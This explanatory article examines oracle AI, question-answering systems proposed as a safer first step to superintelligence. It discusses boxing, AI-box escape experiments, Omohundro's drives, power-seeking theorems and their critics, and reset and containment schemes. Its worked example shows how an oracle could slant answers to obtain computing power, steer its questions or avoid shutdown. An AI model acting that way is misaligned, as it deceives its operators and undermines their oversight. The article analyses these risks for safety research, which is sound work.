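# Oracle AI: question-answering machines as a first step to advanced AI, and their incentives to escape restriction

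## What an oracle AI is

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. Suppose a drug company asks one whether a new blood-pressure drug will work in a large trial, and it answers "70% yes". It takes no further action, such as booking hospital beds or sending emails. The company's staff weigh the figure against the cost of the trial and decide whether to go ahead.

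The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Those answers can still have large effects, for example if a company spends two hundred million dollars because the oracle answered "70% yes".

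Weak oracles are common. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, repeats his example of a pocket calculator, which is an oracle for arithmetic. The proposals concern a much stronger system, a superintelligence, which is far better than people at almost all intellectual work. In a lecture, Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom's definition and remarks that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks adds that the definition has to require breadth because machines have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess.

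A superintelligent oracle would answer the drug question better than any pharmacologist, and it would also answer questions about how to design AI systems. For this reason, some people suggest building one early. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) reports the argument that because an oracle can influence the world only through its user, it might help researchers solve the hard technical and conceptual problems of more independent systems before anyone switches those systems on.

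### The same question put to other machines

An agent is a system that selects outputs for the results they will bring about. An agent whose goal is to get the drug approved may answer the drug question differently. "70% yes" might make the company hesitate, while "95% yes" would release the money, so the agent answers "95% yes". That number is based on a forecast of how the company will react, and only partly on a forecast of what the drug will do. A non-agentic system could have the same knowledge and could predict the company's reaction to each figure if asked, but it does not use that prediction to choose its answer.

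Tool AI is software that presents information or plans and leaves every action to people. For the drug company, a tool might list twenty possible trial designs with the estimated cost and chance of success of each, and a person would pick one. Tools and oracles overlap a good deal, but "oracle" means only that people ask the system questions and it answers them, whatever kind of system it is. In Grace's summary of Bostrom's usage, an oracle might be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or it might be an agent that can act only by answering. The two could look identical from the outside for a long time.

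Bostrom adds two more types, genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A genie told to find out whether the drug works would recruit the patients, run the trial, report the result and stop. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, stresses that each order has a limited scope, so a bounded amount of effort is enough to fulfil it. A sovereign acts on its own aims, possibly over a very long time. A sovereign with the aim of reducing heart disease might test the drug, drop it and move on to a different one before anyone thought to ask about it. The term also covers less grand systems than it suggests. Grace points out that an artificial human being would count as a sovereign, and so would an AI that held an ordinary office job without taking over anything.

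These types overlap. A genie whose owner only ever commands it to answer questions is in effect an oracle. An oracle asked "what steps would get this drug tested and approved?" can produce a genie's results if the company's staff carry out its answer. For this reason, Bostrom holds that the types hardly differ in what they could eventually achieve and differ mainly in which precautions people can take with them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily even a system with no agency of its own can become part of an agent. A user asks what to do to reach some goal, does it, reports what happened and asks again. The system and this loop together make an agent. So whether something is "only an oracle" depends on how people use it as well as on how they built it.

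### Goals, expected reward and instrumental goals

An agent's goal is the result it selects its outputs to achieve. An agent can have a goal without having feelings, and great intelligence doesn't guarantee that the goal is sensible. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. His example is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

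Designers often express a goal as a reward, a number that a program hands to the system according to how things turned out. Since outcomes are uncertain, the system has to work with expected reward: the reward for each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up. Suppose the machine has to answer a plain "yes" or "no" about the drug and gets 1 point for being right and 0 for being wrong. If the drug has a 70% chance of working, then for the answer "yes":

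expected reward = (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

Answering "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7 and answering "no" has an expected reward of 0.3, so a system that maximises expected reward answers "yes". The calculation doesn't include the interests of the patients or the company. Either a better drug or an easier trial would increase the expected reward of "yes".

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal, as people seek money. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone does this for its own sake, but it prevents trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else a person cares about. He argues that a few instrumental goals would serve so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

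Staying in existence is the clearest case. An agent whose final goal extends into the future will usually achieve it better by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if its designers gave it no interest in survival for its own sake. Bostrom is wary of calling this a "drive" because the word suggests a human psychological urge. Similarly, saying that a machine "wants" more computing power is shorthand for saying that it selects outputs that will get it more computing power.

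The argument that an AI would try to preserve itself applies only to an agent with a goal that extends into the future. Whether it applies to a particular oracle therefore depends on the system's internal workings, which the word "oracle" doesn't specify.

### No means, no goals, no way out

People who call oracles safe may mean any of three things: that the system has no means to act, that it has no goals, or that its operators keep it in a sealed environment, usually called a box. Writers often shift between these claims. LessWrong's entry first describes an oracle as unable to act in the world, but later acknowledges that an oracle is never causally cut off from the world, since it receives questions and gives answers. Arbital's *Oracle* notes that people often assume oracles are boxed, and sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles. *Risks and mitigation strategies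 for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) introduces the oracle as a confined AI without physical manipulators, which combines confinement with lack of means, although it later clearly separates restrictions on what a system can do from control over its motivation.

The claims need separating because each can be true while the others are false. Bengio and colleagues help here by treating agency as a matter of degree, which depends on a system's intelligence, on how far it is directed at goals, and on its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind intact. Such a person may be brilliant and have any number of goals. Nor has anyone sealed them off, since visitors come and go and the radio is on. They simply cannot act. (Strictly, this fits only the complete form of the condition.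 Many patients can still move their eyes and answer yes or no by blinking, which puts them in much the position of an oracle.)

A system can also lack goals even when it is unconfined and has many ways to affect the world. Grace imagines an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books without trying to bring about any particular outcome. Someone could connect it to the internet and let it publish every night. Its books might change what thousands of people believe about blood-pressure drugs, but it would not have chosen its sentences for that effect.

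A boxed AI can still be an agent with both goals and the means to pursue them. Armstrong describes extreme physical precautions in which the AI sits inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, surrounded by high explosives, in a concrete bunker. A text channel still runs out of the bunker, because the AI would be useless without one. Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that a system on an isolated computer has some ways to affect the world as long as it can interact with its operators. For example, an answer of "70% yes" may lead people to run a clinical trial.

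The claim about means can therefore never be wholly true of a working oracle, because an oracle is useful only if its answers reach someone, and this gives it some influence. Designers can limit that influence, for instance by allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined", but they can't remove it. The case for an oracle's safety must then rest on what the system selects its answers for, or on its designers' judgment that such a narrow channel can do little harm.

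*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which uses diagrams of cause and effect to analyse AI systems, treats a question-answering system's incentive to influence the world as separate from its ability to do so. A designer could leave the incentive in place but ensure that the system lacks the ability whenever it has the incentive.

Some people dispute that an answering machine could lack goals. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argues that a system able to pick good answers out of an enormous space of bad ones needs a goal of answering questions, and that this goal will lead to subgoals such as acquiring information and improving its own code. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A program can search for the most accurate figure without taking into account what will happen once someone reads it, and on the definition above that does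 not make it an agent. The definition does not settle the harder question of whether a very powerful search would also leave its own effects out of account.

### Learning from data and learning from results

An AI system could acquire a goal through training, even if nobody wrote one in. Modern systems get most of their behaviour from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that it scores better on some measure. The choice of measure affects what goal, if any, the system acquires.

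Suppose engineers train a machine to predict whether drug trials will succeed, using the records of ten thousand finished trials. For each trial, the machine outputs a probability of success. The training program compares this with the recorded outcome and adjusts the machine to reduce the error. The outcomes were recorded before the machine made any predictions, so its predictions could not have affected them, and the training rewards only accuracy.

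Now suppose the engineers train the machine by rewarding it for results. It answers a question about a new drug, the company acts on the answer, and eighteen months later the program gives the machine a point if the trial succeeded. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise its expected future rewards, usually giving less weight to later ones. The training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the points. Sound pharmacology would earn a point, but an answer that nudged the company towards recruiting healthier patients would earn the same point. With enough of this training, the system may become an agent, meaning that it chooses its answers for their effects.

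Training on data does not by itself make a system non-agentic. Much of the available data is writing by people who had goals. A machine that learns to continue drug companies' press releases will learn to write that the drug works. Bengio and colleagues say that imitating people is one way an AI could learn to deceive and to preserve itself. Their proposed Scientist AI is a non-agentic predictor that would explain why people write what they write instead of imitating them. They also hold that a system can model agents without being an agent.

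Two questions recur throughout the subject. The first is whether anyone can build a capable oracle before more dangerous systems arrive. Bengio and colleagues say the leading AI companies already focus on general-purpose agents, so an oracle would have to come quickly, or be useful enough that people were content to wait for those agents. The second is whether an oracle would have an incentive to seek more than its makers give it, such as extra computing power, easier questions, or a wider channel to the people who read its answers.

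## Why an answering machine might seek computing power and freedom, 1993 to 2025

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that he expected machines of superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. The written version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), contains an early argument against trusting a confined machine that only gives people information. Vinge was responding to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had suggested confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could safely examine and use their results.

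Vinge asks the reader to imagine being under house arrest, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for the masters. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge writes, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring about release. The masters would follow the advice because it was helpful or looked helpful.

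Speed helps the prisoner less than it seems to, because it gives more time to think but no more evidence about the masters. If they take one minute to reply, the prisoner waits nearly two years. Vinge's own argument didn't depend much on speed. He calls fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubts that a dog's mind, sped up, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He expected the machines that mattered most to differ from people more deeply than in speed, so the house-arrest analogy is a poor guide to them.

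Vinge also objected to building rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He preferred research that joined people and computers more closely, and he thought the decision-support programs of the day might already be too "oracular", because they gave users information but took too little guidance from them.

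In his house-arrest story, Vinge assumes that the machine wants to leave, as a human prisoner would. He remarks that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, but he doesn't explain why it would want to escape. He also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined an ultraintelligent machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's machine gives helpful advice, as Vinge's prisoner does, and the story gives no reason to expect a real machine to resemble the prisoner rather than Good's docile machine.

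### Role-playing the prisoner

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested the persuasion half of Vinge's claim. In his experiment, one person plays an AI in a box and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They type to each other, and the AI's player wins if the gatekeeper chooses to let the AI out. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the first two sessions, in which Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, and both let him out. The players kept their conversations secret, so only the results are public. According to a wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky later played three more sessions and lost two, for a total of three releases in five.

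Michael Wiik, a reader of the mailing list where the announcement appeared, replied that he wasn't sure what such experiments would prove, and asked what would happen if the AI's player lied. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on whether anyone has broken the protocol, and has to send the email announcing the release. This deals with cheating but does little to address Wiik's doubt about what the experiments would prove.

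The results count against the claim that text alone cannot persuade a person who has decided to keep the box shut to open it. If a human managed it three times, a much more capable persuader probably could too. But five sessions with volunteers from a small circle aren't enough to estimate a success rate, and the stakes were trivial. Yudkowsky stood to pay ten dollars if he failed in the first session and twenty in the second. *AI Box Role Plays*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, describes how the artificial setting could bias the result either way. A real gatekeeper would have the world at stake and should be harder to persuade. However, a real gatekeeper might open the box out of a sincere belief that the consequences would be better, while a player trying to win can ignore everything that happens inside the story.

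The larger gap is that the sessions, like Vinge's argument, can't show whether an oracle would try to escape. The rules gave Yudkowsky the goal of getting out, so the sessions are evidence only about whether a box would hold against something that was trying to leave.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a motive in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that advanced AI systems will show certain tendencies whatever their design. He calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, makes the argument using the example of a chess-playing robot.

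Omohundro's chess robot has no goal except chess. It would resist being unplugged because it can't play when it is turned off, and it would seek more computing hardware, energy and time because these would let it play more and better chess. Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed robot would also copy itself onto other people's machines and steal resources. It would try to improve its own program too, because an improvement made now would help in every later game. He expected barriers against this behavior to fail, because he thought an intelligent system with a reason to get past a barrier would treat it as another problem to solve.

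Omohundro used economics to explain why a machine might pursue a goal so single-mindedly. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep travelling in a circle, spending money on every leg without ending up better off. According to a theorem, an agent can avoid all such losses only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility, where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. Omohundro thought that a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove such weaknesses in its preferences, and so come to resemble an agent that maximises expected utility.

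The theorem is less useful for an oracle than for a chess robot. Omohundro says a system is exploited when it loses resources without compensating benefit "according to its own values". A program that ranks answers by accuracy and has no preferences about what happens in the world lacks the relevant values, so nobody can exploit it through circular preferences and it has no such weakness to repair. Omohundro also defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, which makes it an agent. He says it makes no difference whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers, but his argument covers those designs only so far as they pursue goals.

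*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then you should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to an oracle whose goal is to "answer as many questions correctly as possible". If its goal is only to "answer this question correctly", shutdown would not interfere with that goal once the oracle has answered.

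The chess robot in the talk might also keep a count of its wins in a register, a small piece of computer memory. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can change the number without playing chess. This example is relevant to any system that learns from a score. An oracle whose goal is a high recorded score would similarly gain more from access to the scoring computer than from improving its answers.

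### One hundred questions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied this kind of reasoning to oracles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that an oracle would have an incentive to acquire more computing power and to control the questions people ask it, but he still recommends building one.

A small calculation shows how much these are worth. The drug company's oracle has 100 yes-or-no questions ahead of it and earns one point for each correct answer. It is right 80% of the time, so its expected total is 80 points. It could instead throw away its first answer on a bid for more computers, for example by replying that it can't settle the question without them. That reply earns nothing. If the company buys the computers, the oracle will be right 95% of the time on the other 99 questions:

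total if the bid succeeds = 0 + (99 × 0.95) = 94.05

If the company ignores the request and moves on to the next question:

total if the bid fails = 0 + (99 × 0.80) = 79.2

So the oracle risks 0.8 of a point for a chance at 14.85 more. Writing p for the probability that the company buys the computers, the bid beats an honest answer when

(p × 94.05) + ((1 − p) × 79.2) > 80

which works out to p greater than about 0.054. The bid is worth making at anything above roughly a 5% chance of success.

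A stricter company might switch the oracle off for good after a failed bid. Failure would then leave the oracle with a total of zero, so a bid is worthwhile only if p × 94.05 is more than 80, which needs about an 85% chance of success. If the oracle's goal covers only the answer it is giving now, an honest answer is worth 0.80 and a bid is worth 0, however likely it is to succeed, because the computers would arrive too late to help.

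Even a short run of questions can give the machine a reason to seek more hardware. A bid that is certain to work loses it 0.80 of a point, but the new hardware adds 0.15 to each later answer, which more than makes up the loss after six more answers. The run therefore needs at least seven questions, including the one used for the bid, for the machine to come out ahead.

Instead of throwing away a whole answer, the oracle could perhaps give one that is nearly as good as its best and also makes the company want more servers. If the slant lowers its score by only 0.05 of a point, and failure carries no other penalty, the break-even probability of success falls to about one in three hundred. Losing points is therefore a weak deterrent, and most of the deterrence comes from the company noticing the slant and acting on it.

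The same figures can illustrate Russell's other incentive, which is to make later questions easier. The oracle might answer the first question in a way that steers the company towards drugs whose chemistry everyone understands, on which it is right 95% of the time. Its total would rise to 94.05 without anyone buying anything. The company could weaken this incentive by awarding points only for beating a standard statistical model on the same question, since easy questions would then earn little. The incentive to gain computing power is harder to weaken this way, because more power would give better answers to the same questions, which the company wants to reward.

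### What the bid depends on

An oracle has reason to seek computing power or freedom only if they would help it achieve a goal. An oracle that earns points for accuracy has such a reason as long as its accuracy can still improve. A pocket calculator that already gets every sum right would gain nothing from a bigger processor, even if it had the goal of answering correctly. An oracle whose goal was to report what a particular textbook says about a drug would also have little to gain.

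For an oracle to have a reason to seek computing power and freedom, its goal must also extend beyond the current answer. Some designers hope to prevent this by resetting the system after each answer. But the incentive depends on which results the oracle selects its answers for, and a system with no memory of the last question can still favour an answer because of its effect on the next one.

To compare 94.05 with 80, the oracle also has to represent that more questions are coming, that it runs on computers, that the company reads its replies and that the company can buy hardware. An oracle trained only on pharmacology, with no information about itself, could not plan the bid, but it might still learn to make one. Over many training runs that included real purchases, a chance remark about servers would eventually precede a high total reward, and training would reinforce the remark whether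 or not the system represented why it worked.

Finally, the oracle needs a route from answers to resources. Here that route is a manager with a budget who takes its replies seriously, and p measures how good the route is. An oracle that can output only "yes" or "no" to questions about clinical trials has a very poor way to ask for servers, though it may still be able to influence which drug the company looks at next.

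Nothing on this list involves resentment of confinement or valuing freedom for its own sake. But the list is fairly demanding, and proponents of the general argument often make claims that sound much less conditional. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that drivers have many destinations but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel sometimes. It adds that the danger from a machine with strange goals comes from its indifference to people and requires no malice. The comparison is fair for long journeys, but someone driving to the corner shop doesn't stop for fuel. Whether it applies to oracles depends largely on how far-reaching their goals are.

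### A theorem about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to prove a version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. They use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. The model has a finite list of possible states of the world, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

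The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values future rewards. A reward two steps away counts for γ × γ of its full value, a reward three steps away for γ × γ × γ, and so on. An agent with γ close to 1 values distant rewards almost as much as near ones, while an agent with γ equal to 0 considers only the next state.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To find the power of a state, they take many possible reward functions, work out the most that an optimal agent could collect from that state under each of them, and average the results:

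POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down permanently has a power of 1/2, because it will stay in one state forever and the average reward of one state is 1/2. A machine that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states, its power is 3/4. Under this definition, a machine with more options has more power, regardless of what those options are.

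The proof relies on symmetry between reward functions. For example, suppose a machine can end up in one of four permanent conditions: switched off, or running in way A, B or C. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these conditions in 24 different orders, and a far-sighted agent will always head for the condition with a reward of 4. That condition is "switched off" in six of the orders. In the other eighteen, or three-quarters, the agent does best by staying on.

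The orders that favour shutdown can never outnumber those that favour staying on. In any order where shutdown is best, swapping the rewards for "switched off" and A makes staying on best, and different orders always give different results after the swap. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of environments. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, and certain conditions on which states are reachable hold, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second, whichever reward function one starts from.

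Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so relatively few reward functions tend to favour it. In Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other lasting states reachable. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die at once, even those unrelated to the game's score. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed share of rearrangements of a reward function that favour avoiding shutdown in the original paper's main example from one half to three-quarters. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

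Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They show that the action most likely to be optimal can lead to less power. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with more power (3/4 against 2/3), yet going north-east is twice as likely to be optimal, because for most reward functions the trip north is a detour. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower anyone else.

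### Does the theorem cover an oracle?

An oracle that maximises its total score over 100 questions fits the model reasonably well, because it chooses actions for later reward and some answers leave it with more computers or more time to run than others. This is still an idealisation, since Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world.

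Whether seeking power is optimal depends on the discount rate, γ. Turner and colleagues note that when γ is 0 and every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, an action that leads to more options is no more likely to be optimal than one that leads to fewer. In their model, this case corresponds to an oracle whose goal covers only its present answer. If the drug company's questions never ran out, a bid that was sure to succeed would be worthwhile only if γ were above about 0.84.

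The oracle's answers must also affect its future. Suppose the company fixed all 100 questions in advance, never changed the hardware and never ended the run early. Every answer would then lead to the same sequence of situations, and the oracle would have no extra options to seek.

A system that learned only to match the records of finished drug trials is even further from meeting the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers agents that maximise reward over future states, so it does not apply to this kind of predictor unless the predictor has somehow acquired such a goal.

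Even for the scored oracle, the theorem adds little. The vote includes rearrangements that reward the machine for being off, or for the company's bankruptcy, and nobody proposes to train an oracle on those. The company knows which reward function it used, so it can work out the incentive directly, as in the 100-question example, without considering which action would be best under most other reward functions. An oracle that earns points only by answering loses points when it shuts down, which gives it enough reason to avoid shutdown.

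The company could also deliberately choose one of the unusual reward functions. It might credit the oracle with 0.80 of a point for every question left unanswered after a shutdown, so that the oracle loses nothing by being switched off. This would make the oracle easier to switch off but harder to deter from bidding for computers. Without the credit, the threat of shutdown meant that the oracle would bid only if it had at least an 85% chance of success. With the credit, a failed bid earns 79.2 points whether the company shuts the oracle down or ignores the bid, so the threshold drops back to about 5%.

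### The critics

Three philosophers have since examined the argument in detail. Each accepts part of it, and they mainly dispute how much one can predict from it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. To show that the second doesn't follow from the first, he writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger, and Thorstad finds that the usual defences of it support only the weaker two.

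He makes several objections to the theorem. One is that it concerns shutdown, and avoiding shutdown doesn't in itself give an agent a goal that threatens anybody. A more damaging one uses an invented region called Dreamland, which replaces the single "switched off" state with a huge network of harmless states, each a variation on counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in and staying there. If what most reward functions favour predicts how agents behave, engineers therefore have an easy way to retire dangerous ones. The natural reply is that any sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep and would treat all of Dreamland as it treats being off, but that would mean the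 number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent from what most rearrangements of its rewards would lead it to do. An agent that places its highest reward on shutdown will shut down, even if most rearrangements would have kept it running. Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this objection, acknowledging that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

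These objections seem right about the theorem as a forecast, but they are much weaker against the 100-question example, which does not depend on a vote. An oracle that earns points for correct answers would earn none in Dreamland, however many rooms Dreamland had, and it would prefer more computers because they would raise its score. Thorstad's distinction between ordinary and catastrophic pursuit of power also matters less here than in the debate he is addressing, because an oracle that slants its answers to obtain servers is unreliable even if it never wants more than a roomful of them.

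The bank robbery comparison suggests that an oracle might have other values that outweigh the gain. Thorstad thinks this is plausible for modern systems. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a system can learn more than the goal it is given, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will choose when its score depends on the choice. Thorstad also reports a case that points the other way. An agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. He expects broad training to make such mistakes rarer.

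In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from a similar distinction, between what would help an agent pursue its ends and what the agent is likely to seek. He says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then assumes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires are likely to favour.

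Gallow proves that in a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer option A to option B or B to A. With three or more options, she is biased towards those that leave less to chance. The bias can be modest. In his illustration, Sia picks the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, where an unbiased choice would give each a third. When one decision leads to another, he also finds biases towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources.

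The result for single decisions is only weak evidence against the original argument, because the point of getting resources is to be better placed for later decisions. Gallow's analysis of sequences of decisions is more relevant, and there the biases can conflict. An early act that opens up more later choices may also make the future less predictable. When asked about one such case in an online discussion, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The oracle's bid for computers looks like another such case, because it would let the oracle do more later but its outcome is uncertain.

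In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources or improving her own mind would only delay her. The same would apply to an oracle whose goal is to answer the current question. Gallow also asks why an intelligent machine needs desires, since so much existing technology performs tasks without them. He sets this question aside for the sake of argument, but it may be the most important one he raises for oracles.

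Because Gallow assumes random desires, his results also give little reassurance about the particular desire that training would tend to produce in an oracle. He regards it as a fair concern that a machine trained for a task is more likely to end up with a desire to perform that task than with any of the countless alternatives. An oracle trained to score well on questions is then likely to have a goal related to scoring well. More computing power would help it achieve that goal, even if it would do nothing for an agent with an arbitrary wish about the far side of the moon.

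In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals is at least partly true. But he adds that it may not predict much, because one can't always tell which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing its goals. For the drug company's oracle, a larger computer and a more trusting customer are both kinds of power, and which is worth more depends only on its goal. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power.

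### What is left of the argument

If an oracle selects its answers to raise a score that runs over many questions, understands its position, and has readers who can give it things, it has a reason to influence them whenever the likely gain exceeds the likely loss. Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney give no grounds for doubting this conditional claim, which doesn't depend on the power-seeking theorem. Their criticism does undermine the inference from "most possible goals favour power" to "this machine will seek power", and with it any argument that an oracle must be dangerous simply because it is intelligent. Anyone who argues that a particular oracle is dangerous has to say what its goal is and how its training produced that goal.

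The 100-question example offers a smaller-scale parallel to Tarsney's remark about agents close to absolute power. The break-even probabilities of 5% and 85% depend on the scores and on what the company does after a failed bid, while the oracle's actual chance of success depends on how persuasive it is and how well it understands the company. Both abilities are likely to improve as the system does. A weak oracle with a long-range goal might have a 2% chance of talking the company into buying servers, so it would answer honestly. A stronger oracle with the same goal might have a 90% chance, so it would make the bid under either policy. Even after years of honest answers, the company can't tell from the answers alone whether its oracle has no such goal or hasn't yet had good enough odds.

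## The oracle as a first step, 2012 to 2019

Between 2012 and 2019, three works made a guarded case for building an oracle before any superintelligence that acts on its own: *Thinking inside the box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom; Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014); and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). None of them treats an oracle as harmless. They argue that an oracle should be easier to make safe than a machine that acts on its own, and that once the oracle works, people can ask it how to make the other kind of machine safe.

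Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, has the boldest argument that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. It lists groups that disagree about nearly everything, including libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis. If each group built an autonomous AI that it considered safe, the machines would differ as much as the groups do, because each machine would have to share its makers' values. But all the groups would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately, so the specification of a safe oracle can leave out whatever they disagree about.

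Armstrong estimates the saving using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A full account of one group's values would need a very long program, so he concludes that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle. A longer program would be harder to find by guessing, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of candidates. Ten extra digits would make the search about a thousand times longer. But nobody writes software by guessing, and a short description such as "answer accurately" can be very hard to satisfy. Armstrong also advises against taking the estimate too literally.

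A reader of *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, raised a different objection by asking whose questions would be safe to answer. Another commenter there concedes that you would want somebody else's oracle to refuse certain questions, but maintains that everyone wants much the same from their own.

### One question at a time

*Thinking inside the box* tries not to depend on any particular way of programming an AI. It assumes that the AI runs on hardware in one place, such as a computer, and that people can shut it down and restart it without damaging the hardware. The AI's background knowledge sits in a separate, very large database that it can read but can't alter.

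This separation makes it practical to reset the oracle after every answer. The operators restore its working memory to the starting state, so it loses the question, the answer and any plans it had formed. It keeps its knowledge of pharmacology, which is stored in the database. According to Armstrong's companion paper, resetting prevents certain kinds of long-term plan.

Bostrom's version changes the oracle's goal as well as wiping its memory, because wiping the memory would not be enough if the goal still covered later questions. The operators load a single question before they start the program, and the oracle's goal is to answer it and then stop. To ask something else, they reset the machine and load the new question. Bostrom proposes this to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate people into asking easier questions, an incentive Russell later described as well. For the drug company,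 100 questions become 100 separate runs, and in each run the oracle gains nothing from computers that the company buys afterwards.

More computing power could still improve the answer if it arrived during the run, before the oracle replied. Bostrom would therefore also restrict the oracle to a fixed number of computational steps and a stored body of information, such as a snapshot of the internet. The company would also need to allow only one output per run. If the oracle could reply that it needs more servers and then continue with the same question, the reset would come too late to remove its motive to get them.

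These restrictions rely on concepts that a very capable system might revise. For example, the designers might define "designated resources" in terms of physical objects such as computers. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence could discover that some of our present categories are mistaken, just as scientists dropped the idea of phlogiston, a substance they once used to explain fire. It would then be unclear what a goal written in the old categories requires. Armstrong raises the same problem and the more everyday one of how to define "the oracle". The definition has to cover exact copies, slightly modified copies, and any collection of smaller programs that together behave as the oracle would. If it misses the modified copies, a limit on the oracle's computing steps does not apply to them.

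Physical containment adds more protection, and Armstrong thinks developers already have a good idea of how to provide it. He expects more from research on motives.

### What counts as an accurate answer

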